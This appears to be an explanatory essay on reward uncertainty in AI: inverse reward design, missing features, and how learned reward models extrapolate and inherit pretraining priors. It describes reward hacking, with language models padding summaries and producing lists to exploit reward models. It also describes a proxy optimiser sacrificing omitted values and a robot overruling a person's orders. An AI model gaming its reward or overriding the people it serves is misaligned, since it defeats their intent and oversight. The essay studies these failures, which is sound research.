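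*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference on a small grid, using a demonstration in place of a written reward. The robot knows the reward of every square except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees a single demonstration, which is compatible with both crossing this square and going round it. When the robot plans with the mean of its posterior, crossing is worth 8.0 and going round 5.2, so it crosses. When it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so the robot goes round.

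### Two worst-case rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make Rob cautious by planning for the worst case over a set of weights w₁, w₂, … drawn from the posterior. The per-path rule gives each path its lowest total under any one of the sampled rewards:

score of a path = lowest value of wᵢ · (features of the whole path)

The per-step rule looks for the worst sampled reward separately at every step and adds up the results:

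score of a path = sum over its steps of the lowest value of wᵢ · (features of that step)

Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava and one of ice, neither of which appeared in training. The shortcut carries no other penalty, and the detour carries a penalty of 4. One sampled reward has lava at −10 and ice at +10, and another has lava at +10 and ice at −10. The shortcut totals 0 under both, so Rob takes it under the per-path rule. The per-step rule combines the −10 for lava from one reward with the −10 for ice from the other. The resulting total of −20 is lower than under any single reward in the sample, and Rob takes the detour.

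In a preliminary comparison, the per-step rule was substantially more robust. The researchers suspect this is because Rob has only a limited sample of rewards. The per-step rule needs one sampled reward that penalises lava and one, possibly different, that penalises ice. The per-path rule needs a single sampled reward that captures the worst case for every terrain at once. If each of three unfamiliar terrains gets a heavy penalty in a tenth of the posterior, independently of the others, only one reward in a thousand penalises all three. A sample of 100 rewards has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such reward, though for each terrain it almost certainly contains at least one reward that penalises it. If the researchers are right, a more accurate sampler might narrow the gap between the two rules.

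The per-step rule is also easier to use because it gives every square a fixed score, so Rob can plan as it would with any other reward function. Scores under the per-path rule can't be split up by square, so Rob needs a different optimisation method to find the best path.

Under both rules, the prior still determines what Rob does about lava, because the sampled lava weights come from it. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the lowest of 10 samples is about −15 on average, and the lowest of 100 is about −25. If a detour lowered the total reward by 20, Rob would typically cross one square of lava with 10 samples and take the detour with 100. Doubling the standard deviation would double both penalties, and Rob would usually take the detour in either case.

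The researchers also had to pick a reference point for comparing the sampled rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward of every path leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the sampled rewards have no common zero. The choice of reference point determines what Rob falls back on when it is very unsure.

### What the model leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. They also note that the reward has to be a weighted sum of the features, which fails if the features are badly chosen. If Rob described each square by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weights would match what Alice thinks of grass, dirt and lava. All the candidate rewards would then be wrong, so no prior over them could help. Another limit they list is that Rob has to solve planning problems throughout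 the inference, which becomes too slow in complex environments.

The model treats the designer's errors as independent, but real designers make systematic mistakes. Someone who forgets about lava on one map will probably forget about it on the next. This assumption matters for *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which lets a designer write a separate proxy for each of several environments and treats all the proxies as observations of one true reward. The robot learns about lava this way only if at least one of the environments contains it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) instead has the robot seek further evidence from the designer.

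Combining evidence can also go wrong when the model of the designer is inaccurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who has asked for the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. Her options run from 9 hours for $1 to 1 hour for $9, with two compromises in between. If the assistant has modelled one of these sources of evidence badly, every candidate reward may make either her request or her past purchases very improbable. Rescaling those tiny probabilities can give a meaningless posterior. The researchers propose that the assistant fall back on a broader distribution that includes rewards favouring the compromises, and check with Alice before booking.

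### Work since 2025

The closest recent research infers rewards from demonstrations, and much of it tries to reduce the computation this takes. Bajgar and colleagues avoid repeated planning by first estimating the long-run value of each action, then working back from these values to the rewards. Their method can learn from raw pixels in the video games Pong and Space Invaders, which they describe as a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

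They also tested the accuracy of the resulting uncertainty estimates on 100 random grids of 64 squares. The demonstrations covered at most 25 squares of each grid, yet the method's 90 per cent intervals contained a square's true reward 90 per cent of the time. However, the researchers drew the true rewards from the distribution that the learner used as its prior. The result shows that the approximation is good, but it cannot show what would happen if the prior were mistaken, which is the difficulty with lava.

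Caution brought little benefit on these grids. Planning for the worst tenth of cases instead of with the average reward lowered the score from 70.8 to 66.9, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the best possible behaviour 100. The average result in the worst tenth of cases, judged by a more exact posterior, rose only from 49.0 to 49.7. Lavaland probably made caution look more useful than these grids did, because the one unfamiliar thing there was always a hazard.

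A larger setting also needs a more elaborate prior. For the video games, Bajgar and colleagues had to define how similar two screens are, which determines how far evidence about one screen carries over to another. They chose the components of that definition by hand and weighted them differently for each game. A different definition could lead to different conclusions about a screen that appeared in no demonstration.

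*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to language models to find out which objectives they have come to follow. It reports that the posterior narrows over successive rounds of evidence. As with Alice's proxy, evidence that doesn't bear directly on a feature can narrow the posterior for that feature only if the prior links it to features the evidence does bear on.

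*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also treats the true reward as unknown and the proxy as limited information about it, but its agent maximises the proxy as it stands, without inferring what the designer meant. The paper proves that under certain conditions this leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. An IRD agent would instead infer what else the designer might have meant, although for anything missing from training its conclusions would come from the prior.

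Robots that learn their rewards from people still have Alice's problem with unfamiliar things. In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a reward function trained on demonstrations with a paintbrush may assign arbitrary values to situations involving modelling clay, even if the clay serves the same purpose in the task.

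## Hazards the reward cannot describe

A robot can be unsure about lava only if its candidate rewards disagree about lava. Rob's candidate rewards disagreed in the side-effects test because Rob had a lava detector. Without one, Rob has to recognise lava from general-purpose measurements, and perhaps none of them reveal it.

Suppose Rob measures how bright each square is compared with a mid-grey card. The reading is 2 for dirt, −4 for grass and 20 for the target. If Alice values them at 0.1, −0.2 and 1, training can set the brightness weight to 0.05. Lava has a reading of 3, which adds 0.15 to lava's reward. Whatever else Rob can detect about lava depends on its other instruments. A thermometer would read 0 on all familiar terrains and 10 on lava.

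| What Rob measures | Reward of a lava square, under any candidate that fits training | Can caution help? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, and whether the square is lava | 0.15 + lava weight | Yes |
| Brightness and warmth | 0.15 + 10 × warmth weight | Yes, if the prior leaves the warmth weight uncertain |
| Brightness only | 0.15 | No |

If brightness is the only feature the reward can use, Rob treats lava as a slightly better kind of dirt. All the candidate reward functions that fit the training lead to this mistake, so varying the prior over them would not reveal it.

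### Lava without a lava detector

Hadfield-Menell's team ran a harder version of Lavaland in which Rob gets 50 measurements of each square instead of a terrain label. The measurements are partly random, but their averages and how they vary together depend on the terrain. Alice values the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgets that there might be lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built Alice's proxy in two ways. In the first, they sampled 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains and used linear regression to find weights that predicted her values from the 50 raw measurements. In the second, they trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, and gave each label the value she had chosen.

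With the regression proxy, the results resembled those of the tests with a lava detector. Rob avoided the lava when it used IRD and planned cautiously, whereas a robot that followed the proxy literally was more likely to drive into it. A simplified calculation shows why this can work. If all squares of the same terrain gave identical readings, behaviour in training could reveal at most three numbers, the rewards of a dirt square, a grass square and a target square. Many different sets of 50 weights produce the same three rewards but give different rewards for lava. If lava's readings were a blend of the familiar ones, however, all these sets would give lava the same reward. For example, if its readings fell halfway between those of dirt and the target, that reward would be 0.55, and Rob would drive in.

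Every method did worse with the classifier. The classifier had only three labels, so it had to give lava one of them, however strange the readings. Because it labelled each square separately, there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as a target, and that square would attract a robot that followed the proxy literally.

IRD had a different difficulty because its candidate rewards were weighted sums of the raw measurements, while the proxy's rewards jumped whenever the readings crossed a boundary between labels. Rob had to find weights that produced similar behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about them. The regression proxy was already a weighted sum of the raw measurements, so finding the weights was much easier.

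If the candidate rewards had used only the labels, Rob could not have been uncertain about lava in particular, because a lava square labelled "dirt" would have had the same reward as dirt under every candidate. A designer who builds a proxy on a classifier therefore has reason to keep the raw measurements available for the inference.

### How an encoding can exclude the true reward

A short calculation shows how the true reward can go missing when a robot sees only amounts of red, green and blue, the case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about. In their pictures of Lavaland the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. On a screen, pure yellow is pure red plus pure green, so if these colour values are the only features,

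reward(target) = red weight + green weight = reward(lava) + reward(grass)

If the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2, lava has to be worth 1.2. Rob would conclude from a map with no lava that lava is better than the target. The candidates don't include Alice's true reward, in which lava is worth perhaps −100. Cautious planning doesn't help, because even the least favourable candidate that fits her values for grass and the target puts lava at 1.2. Filan remarked in his interview with Hadfield-Menell that Bayesian inference can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the true hypothesis.

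Adding one more feature would make the true reward one of the candidates again. Let "yellowness" be red multiplied by green, which is 1 for the target and 0 for grass and lava. Training can then determine only the green weight, which is −0.2, and the sum of the red and yellowness weights, which is 1.2. Lava's reward is the red weight alone, which could be 1.2, 0 or −100. Rob is now uncertain about lava rather than wrong about it, so its choice depends on the prior.

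### Missing features and superfluous ones

Hadfield-Menell told Filan that many failures of AI systems, in theory and in practice, come from missing features. His example was Facebook, which had features for how much people engaged with the site but none for how much they regretted doing so.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated the effect on a robot that takes orders. In each round, a person orders one of ten actions and sometimes picks a worse one by mistake. The robot can obey, or it can infer the person's weights from all the orders so far and choose the best action under its estimate. With the right features, a robot that infers the weights eventually does better than one that obeys, because it learns to overrule the person's mistakes.

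When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. An order given for a reason the robot can't represent looks to it like a mistake. Suppose three routes take 4, 5 and 6 steps, and the owner orders the middle one because the others cross a puddle. If the number of steps is the robot's only feature, a negative weight favors the shortest route and a positive weight favors the longest. No weight makes the middle route uniquely best, so the robot overrules her.

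Extra features did much less damage. The robot still did better than a purely obedient one, and it was more obedient than a robot with exactly the right features. Milli and colleagues conclude that having too many features is far better than having too few.

However, every feature in their simulation took new random values in every round. The robot could learn that a superfluous feature had zero weight because the person's orders ignored the feature as it varied. A lava detector that reads zero throughout training provides no such evidence. The result is a good reason to add features that will vary in training, but it doesn't show what happens to a feature that stays constant until the robot meets lava.

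### Noticing that no candidate fits

A robot might also be able to detect that it lacks a feature. Milli's team had their robot obey the first ten orders. For each one, it found the weights that best explained that order alone and checked whether they made the ordered action the best available. With the right features, some set of weights should justify almost any single order. If too many orders could not be justified this way, the robot kept obeying. This improved its results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

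Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, developed a similar check for a robot arm that learns when people push it. Suppose a woman pushes the arm away from her body, and the cup it is carrying also moves closer to the table. A robot with a feature for distance from the table, but none for distance from people, may conclude that she wants the cup lower. If that were her aim, though, she could have achieved it with less effort by pushing straight down. The robot compares the squared force of her push, ‖u‖², with that of the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, ‖u*‖²:

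estimated β = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints. The estimate is 3.5 if the two squared forces are 10 and 9, and about 0.39 if they are 10 and 1. Other methods usually fix β in advance. Here the robot estimates it and learns less from the push when the estimate is low, because a low estimate suggests that the person was trying to change something the robot has no feature for.

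Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who corrected the arm during household tasks. When participants corrected something the robot had no feature for, it ended up closer to the desired behaviour than a robot that learned fully from every push. There was no significant difference when it did have a feature for what they corrected. Participants noticed less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at understanding or completing the task. The method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson from a correction but can't teach it what the person meant. In the extreme case where β is zero, every candidate makes the push equally likely, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot falls back on its starting assumptions instead of making a confident mistake.

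In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to demonstrations and found cases where it fails. They asked people to guide a cup from a shelf to a table while keeping it away from their bodies, a concern for which the robot had no feature. As the researchers had hoped, none of the candidates explained the demonstrations from one starting position well. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot did have a feature for distance from the laptop. From one such path, it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop.

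The check can also raise a false alarm. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, although the best path according to the robot's feature went straight down to the table. A single demonstration therefore looked poorly explained, even though the robot had the right feature. Using all 12 demonstrations together gave the right answer. The researchers concede that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a mistaken model of how people act.

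Even a perfect check of this kind would work only if someone responded to the hazard. On a map without lava, Alice never steers Rob around lava, so nothing she does looks puzzling. If Rob later finds a new measurement that predicts what people do, it still can't tell from their behaviour alone whether they value the thing being measured. Hadfield-Menell's example was a pattern of brain activity that might be the pleasant anticipation of ice cream or the trigger for an unwanted tic.

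### When a robot sacrifices what the reward omits

Omitting something from a reward does little harm if the robot happens not to affect it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which the robot will affect it. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the robot's proxy reward includes only some of them.

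Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is their sum. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, and no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose the attributes start at 2, 3, 6 and 7, for a total of 18. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, the system does best by raising each to about 7.1 and reducing the others to zero, which lowers the total to about 14.1. On the way, the total could rise as high as 20, with every attribute at 5, so the early results might look encouraging.

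More generally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still sacrifice a little more of it to increase something the proxy includes. They also prove that the person's utility can end up below any given level, provided at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The person's utility and the use of resources must both increase with every attribute, and the proxy must increase with every attribute it includes. The robot must keep optimising the same proxy until the proxy can go no higher. The proof also needs compactness, a technical condition that roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

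Uncertainty about the weights would not protect an attribute that all the candidate rewards leave out. Suppose they all give positive weights to revenue and engagement and ignore well-being. Their average and a worst-case score over a fixed sample of them would also ignore well-being. A robot that optimises either one still gains by sacrificing well-being for revenue or engagement.

The assumption that everything competes for the same resources is strong. An omitted attribute that doesn't compete with anything in the proxy may be safe. Lava is also a different kind of danger, since it can destroy Rob without Rob gaining anything. The theorem is a good reason to worry about powerful optimisation of an incomplete reward, but it doesn't show that every omission ends in disaster.

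### Would enough features solve the problem?

A designer could respond by giving the robot enough measurements that everything important affects at least one of them. The robot can then be uncertain about a hazard it previously had no way to represent, as happened with the yellowness feature. But every extra measurement needs a weight, and training may provide no information about it. In the simplified version of the 50-measurement test, training fixes at most three combinations of the weights and leaves at least 47 to the prior. With 500 measurements, it would leave at least 497.

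The additional weights also affect how cautious the robot is. Suppose the prior for each weight is an independent bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a new terrain differs from the familiar ones by one unit in each of m independent directions that training left open. The standard deviation of its reward is then

σ × √m

This is about 6.9σ for 47 directions and 22.3σ for 497. A robot that plans for the worst case would try harder to avoid lava, but also fallen leaves or a new doormat if their readings were equally unfamiliar. The designer could make σ smaller to compensate, but she couldn't determine from the training data how much smaller to make it.

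A larger set of candidates also makes gaps harder to detect, because some candidate can explain almost any single action. Bobu and colleagues say the robot would then need many more examples, and more varied ones, to tell that no single candidate explained them all.

Even when a reward includes all the right features, a small error in their weights can matter a great deal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy is correct except that it gives a small reward to an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step towards something else. Reaching the final goal earns M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns M/20 at every step. If M is 100 and each success leads to 1,000 steps without reward, pursuing the final goal earns about 0.1 per step on average, while staying at the instrumental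 goal earns 5, so the agent stays there.

Adding features is still worthwhile when the robot would otherwise confidently mistake lava for bright dirt. A robot that can represent the hazard can avoid it or ask about it, but whether it does either depends on the prior its designer gave it.

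## The priors hidden in neural reward models

Developers train a neural reward model on people's preferences and then use it to train a language model. Nobody writes down a prior for the reward model that could be checked later, as an engineer can for the lava weight. The reward model still scores responses unlike any that people compared, and those scores depend on its architecture, its earlier training and how the developers adjust it.

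### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers usually start from a base model, a language model that has already gone through pretraining on a large body of text, and adapt it to output a single number. They show people a prompt with two responses and record which one each person prefers. The Bradley–Terry formula, which is the noisily rational formula for two options with β = 1, turns scores into probabilities:

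P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If A scores 2 more than B, the formula gives A an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

When the reward model scores A 2 points higher than B, the loss is 0.13 if the person prefers A and 2.13 if she prefers B, so surprising choices change the scores most.

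The formula uses only differences between scores, so scores from different networks have no common zero, as with the sampled rewards in IRD. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) fixed this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

A more serious ambiguity arises when two qualities go together in the data. Suppose that in every recorded pair, one summary has one more relevant fact and ten more words than the other, and people prefer it 88 per cent of the time. A reward of 2 per fact fits these choices perfectly. So does a reward of 0.2 per word, or any mixture in which one fact and ten words together add 2. But these rewards give different scores to a summary with 500 words of padding and no facts.

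### How training settles what the data leave open

Training has to end at one of these rewards, and for a simple weighted sum we can work out which. The usual method, gradient descent, changes each weight a little after every comparison:

change in weight = step size × (1 − P) × (feature of preferred response − feature of rejected response)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The feature difference is 1 for facts and 10 for words, so each step changes the word weight ten times as much as the fact weight. If both weights start at zero, they keep that ratio, and length ends up with about 99 per cent of the credit. If the designer had measured length in tens of words, both differences would have been 1, and facts and length would have received equal credit.

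| Reward | Good summary (3 facts, 30 words) | Padding (no facts, 500 words) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per fact | 6 | 0 |
| 0.2 per word | 6 | 100 |
| Gradient descent, length in words | 6 | 99 |
| Gradient descent, length in tens of words | 6 | 50 |

All four rewards fit the recorded choices equally well. A designer who picks a unit of length probably doesn't think she is expressing a view about padding, but here the unit acts as a prior.

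By the same formula, if no two options in the data differ in the amount of lava, the feature difference for lava is always zero and the data never change the lava weight. The weight keeps its starting value, whether that was zero, a random number, or the result of earlier training, unless the designer also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

A real network is harder to analyse, because it has no separate weight for facts or lava and each adjustment affects many judgements at once. But researchers have found a fairly general tendency called simplicity bias. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which networks trained by small random steps first learned simpler functions that could fit the patterns in their data. This often helps, since a simple rule that fits many examples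 is more likely to hold for the next one than an elaborate list of exceptions. But the simpler rule can also be the wrong one, as in Soares's worry about mechanical dolls. A network may learn "longer is better" because it is simpler than "more relevant facts are better".

### How literally to take the word "prior"

One could make the comparison with Bayesian inference exact. If we set the weights of many networks at random, before any training, the fraction that compute a given function is that function's prior probability. Its posterior probability is the fraction that compute it among only the networks that fit the preference data. If gradient descent arrived at each function about as often as it occurs among those networks, a trained network would be a random draw from the Bayesian posterior.

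The match may not be exact. The outcome of gradient descent can depend on the step size, the order of the examples and when the developers stop, none of which appears in Bayes' rule. Reward models also start from pretrained weights, so a match found in randomly initialised networks might not hold for them. Even if the match were exact, a trained network would give the developers only one sample from the posterior. A Bayesian robot that is unsure about lava can plan with a range of possible lava weights, whereas a single trained network has one score for lava and no record of the other scores that would have fitted the data.

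"Implicit prior" is therefore safest as another name for inductive bias, which is enough to cause the difficulty with unfamiliar situations.

### What networks output far from their data

Many networks consist of units that pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The output of such a network is a series of straight pieces joined at bends. A finite network has finitely many bends, so if one input keeps growing, the output eventually follows a straight line.

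Suppose a robot has learned its reward from rooms at around 20 degrees, where each extra degree added 0.1 to the reward. If the learned function has no more bends at higher temperatures, a square of lava at 1,000 degrees scores 98 more than an ordinary square, and the robot will seek out lava. If each extra degree had subtracted 0.1, the robot would avoid lava just as strongly, so a slight preference about room temperature determines how the robot treats something that could destroy it.

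In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a milder pattern. They trained networks on eight datasets, mostly of images, and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar versions of the data, such as blurred photographs, sketches, or reviews from different customers. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a small classifier to tell the test examples from the training ones. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the networks' outputs generally came to a constant, the best single answer to give without seeing the input. For a network that predicts rewards by minimising squared error, this constant is the average reward in training.

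Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds a fixed number. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that training tunes the weights to the few directions in which familiar examples vary. An unfamiliar input lines up with these directions less well, so the products shrink from layer to layer until the fixed numbers dominate. In the networks they examined, these numbers alone produced roughly the best single answer to give for every input. They also proved related results for a simplified kind of network, in which training tends towards the smallest weights that still separate the examples by a sufficient margin. When such a network is deep and wide, each layer comes to respond to nearly a single direction. This form of simplicity bias can make a network insensitive to the measurement that would distinguish a hazard.

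The two patterns are compatible, because a constant is a straight line with no slope, and a network's output may have almost no slope in directions that training never used. The inputs also differ, since the temperature example pushes one reading to fifty times its usual value along a direction the network has learned to use, while a blurred photograph or a sketch has pixel values in the ordinary range. Text is probably more like the photograph, because even a very strange response consists of familiar words.

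Kang and colleagues found exceptions to this drift towards a constant. When they altered images of digits to fool a network, the outputs moved away from the constant, perhaps because the alterations lined the images up with the network's weights. A network that estimated people's ages also gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise to the photographs. The researchers suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Training pushes a language model towards responses that earn high scores, so it may well find the directions in which the reward model responds strongly. Drift towards a constant is therefore a better guide to the reward model's output in situations the system meets by chance than in those it is trained to seek out.

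Predicting a constant reward for a catastrophic state is less alarming than extrapolating a steep upward line, but it isn't safe. If ordinary squares average zero reward, lava also gets about zero, and the robot crosses it to avoid a detour that would reduce its reward by 4. The IRD robot does the same when it plans with an average lava weight of zero.

The constant that a network's predictions drift towards can also make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for naming what was in a picture, with +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten possible answers, the average reward for giving any particular one is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the pictures became less familiar, the predictions drifted towards −3.5 for every answer and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier trained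 on the same pictures almost never declined, because its training didn't include the penalties for wrong answers. By contrast, a robot that had seen mostly harmless squares would drift towards treating new ones as harmless.

Comparisons between responses don't determine the constant. If a network has to give every response the same score, the formula predicts 50 per cent for each pair, whatever that score is. The penalty that Eisenstein's team used would make the constant zero, roughly the average score of the responses in the data. Kang and colleagues did not test whether preference-trained models follow the pattern, but if they do, a response describing an unheard-of catastrophe would score about the same as an average one.

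### Twenty-five reward models from the same choices

Eisenstein's team measured how much the unplanned part of a reward model can vary. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of T5, a language model from Google. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each copy, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

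The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source. The largest ones predicted people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two of these models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed 57 per cent of the time if they shared their pretraining and 40 per cent if they did not. With 64 summaries to choose from, agreement fell to 43 and 26 per cent.

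Two models can pick different best summaries because several are about equally good, so comparing their scores is more informative. The largest models gave the summaries they rated highest out of 64 an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Some drop is inevitable, because choosing the highest score tends to select summaries that the model overrated. The further drop from 2.63 to 2.35 suggests that models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same things.

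Neither preference data nor scale removed this difference. The pretraining runs also shared an architecture and a source of text, while models from different developers have much less in common.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a mistake

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five models at a time to pick the best of 64 summaries. They then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summary with one from the original language model.

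| Source of the score (largest models) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, averaged | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining, averaged | 90.0% |
| Five with different pretraining, lowest score | 88.3% |

Ensembles with different pretraining did best, and taking the lowest score instead of the average did not improve them. The judge had learned from the same preference data, so it could have shared some of their errors. When the researchers used a separate language model as the judge, ensembles still won more often than single models, but by its ratings, further training also made responses worse in more cases.

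Some errors were common to every member of the ensemble, so averaging could not remove them. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, the share rose to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. On another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because fewer claims leave fewer chances for error.

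An ensemble shows where its members disagree, but they can agree about something they have no evidence on. Suppose five reward models score lava at 4.9, 5, 5, 5 and 5.1. One of the cautious rules that Eisenstein's team tried subtracts the standard deviation from the average, which here lowers the score by less than 0.1. If every model starts with a lava weight of zero and the training data contains no lava, all five weights stay at zero and the models agree completely. If the weights start at random values instead, the disagreement reflects only how widely the designer spread those values.

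Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data. The drift towards a constant could be one reason, because members that all drift towards the same constant may agree more as inputs get further from that data. If they instead follow straight lines with different slopes, their disagreement would grow and give a useful warning. A developer would therefore need to know how the networks extrapolate before taking agreement as a sign that their estimates are reliable.

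Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reports that some researchers put several output layers on one shared network, and others averaged the parameters of several reward models into one. Sharing a network saves a great deal of computing, but the ensemble's members then also share most of what pretraining contributed. Eisenstein's results suggest that differences in pretraining are the most valuable kind of variety.

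### When the language model moves away from the data

People compare responses that the language model produced before reinforcement learning. As training changes the model, its responses become less like the ones people compared. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model departs from its starting point. This keeps its responses closer to the kind the reward model was trained on, but also limits how much the model can improve.

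Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse a case in which the reward network cannot match human judgement exactly. Training finds the best approximation for the starting model's responses, which is generally not the best one for the responses that model produces later. Even unlimited comparisons of the old responses would not fix this. The problem is misspecification. In the case of the padded summary, by contrast, the network could represent the right reward, but the data also fit others.

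The researchers showed the effect directly in a small example with a two-dimensional action. The reward model ranked pairs of actions well at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as the agent's behaviour changed. The true reward rose and then declined. Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble what the language model now produces:

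weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B)

If both responses have become ten times as likely, their comparison counts 100 times as much.

With a 1-billion-parameter language model, two rounds of retraining raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model used in place of people. But the researchers also changed the penalty to measure distance from the most recent version of the model. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the share from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7, so about two thirds of the gain came without correcting the reward model. The correction was also mild, to keep a few enormous weights from swamping the rest. One of the damping steps raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns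 a million into about 1.01.

Reweighting can only use comparisons that someone has made. A language model in principle gives every possible response some probability, so even the strangest would turn up with unlimited data. But if the original model produced a certain kind of response once in a billion attempts, the roughly 278,000 pairs in these experiments would almost certainly contain none to reweight.

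In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model up to date as the language model changes by giving it access to the language model's internal activity, which they found to be related to human preferences. At each stage they retrain a small part of the reward model on new pairs, each made of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group. Their method raised the win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 points on a dialogue benchmark and by 6.3 on summaries. But the labels for the new pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if it wrongly prefers padding, the new pairs will repeat the mistake. The internal activity may carry useful information from the language model's pretraining, but the method adds no new human judgements about unfamiliar responses.

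### Values inherited from the base model

Differences between random seeds show that pretraining matters, but they don't show what it contributes. Christian's team looked for values in ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They used 54 versions of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Using a word list that psychologists had validated, they then compared words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

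The Llama models ranked achievement words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked relationship words higher, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included on average five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama models' included 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, one developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences. The one built on Gemma gave its top score to "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its top score to "Freedom".

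Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the base models. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty ideally multiplies the probability of each response by exp(k × reward), where k sets how strongly the reward counts. Turning this round gives the reward that would convert one language model into another:

implied reward of a response = constant + [log(probability under model 2) − log(probability under model 1)] / k

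Very rare words can produce large differences that never affect behaviour, so the researchers gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use. When they measured the differences from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of model sizes, and the gap generally widened with model size.

They then trained their own reward models from one Gemma and one Llama model, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. More data helped, and in the main experiments roughly 100,000 comparisons were enough to mitigate the difference. A prior's influence should shrink like this when the evidence bears on the question. But a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000,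 although that team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

The gap's persistence is hard to interpret. The researchers used a low learning rate and trained only a limited set of added parameters, so the gap might reflect limits on how much the networks could change rather than a lack of relevant information in the preference data. One-word answers are also very different from the long responses that people usually compare, but that makes them a reasonable test of what a reward model does where it has little direct evidence.

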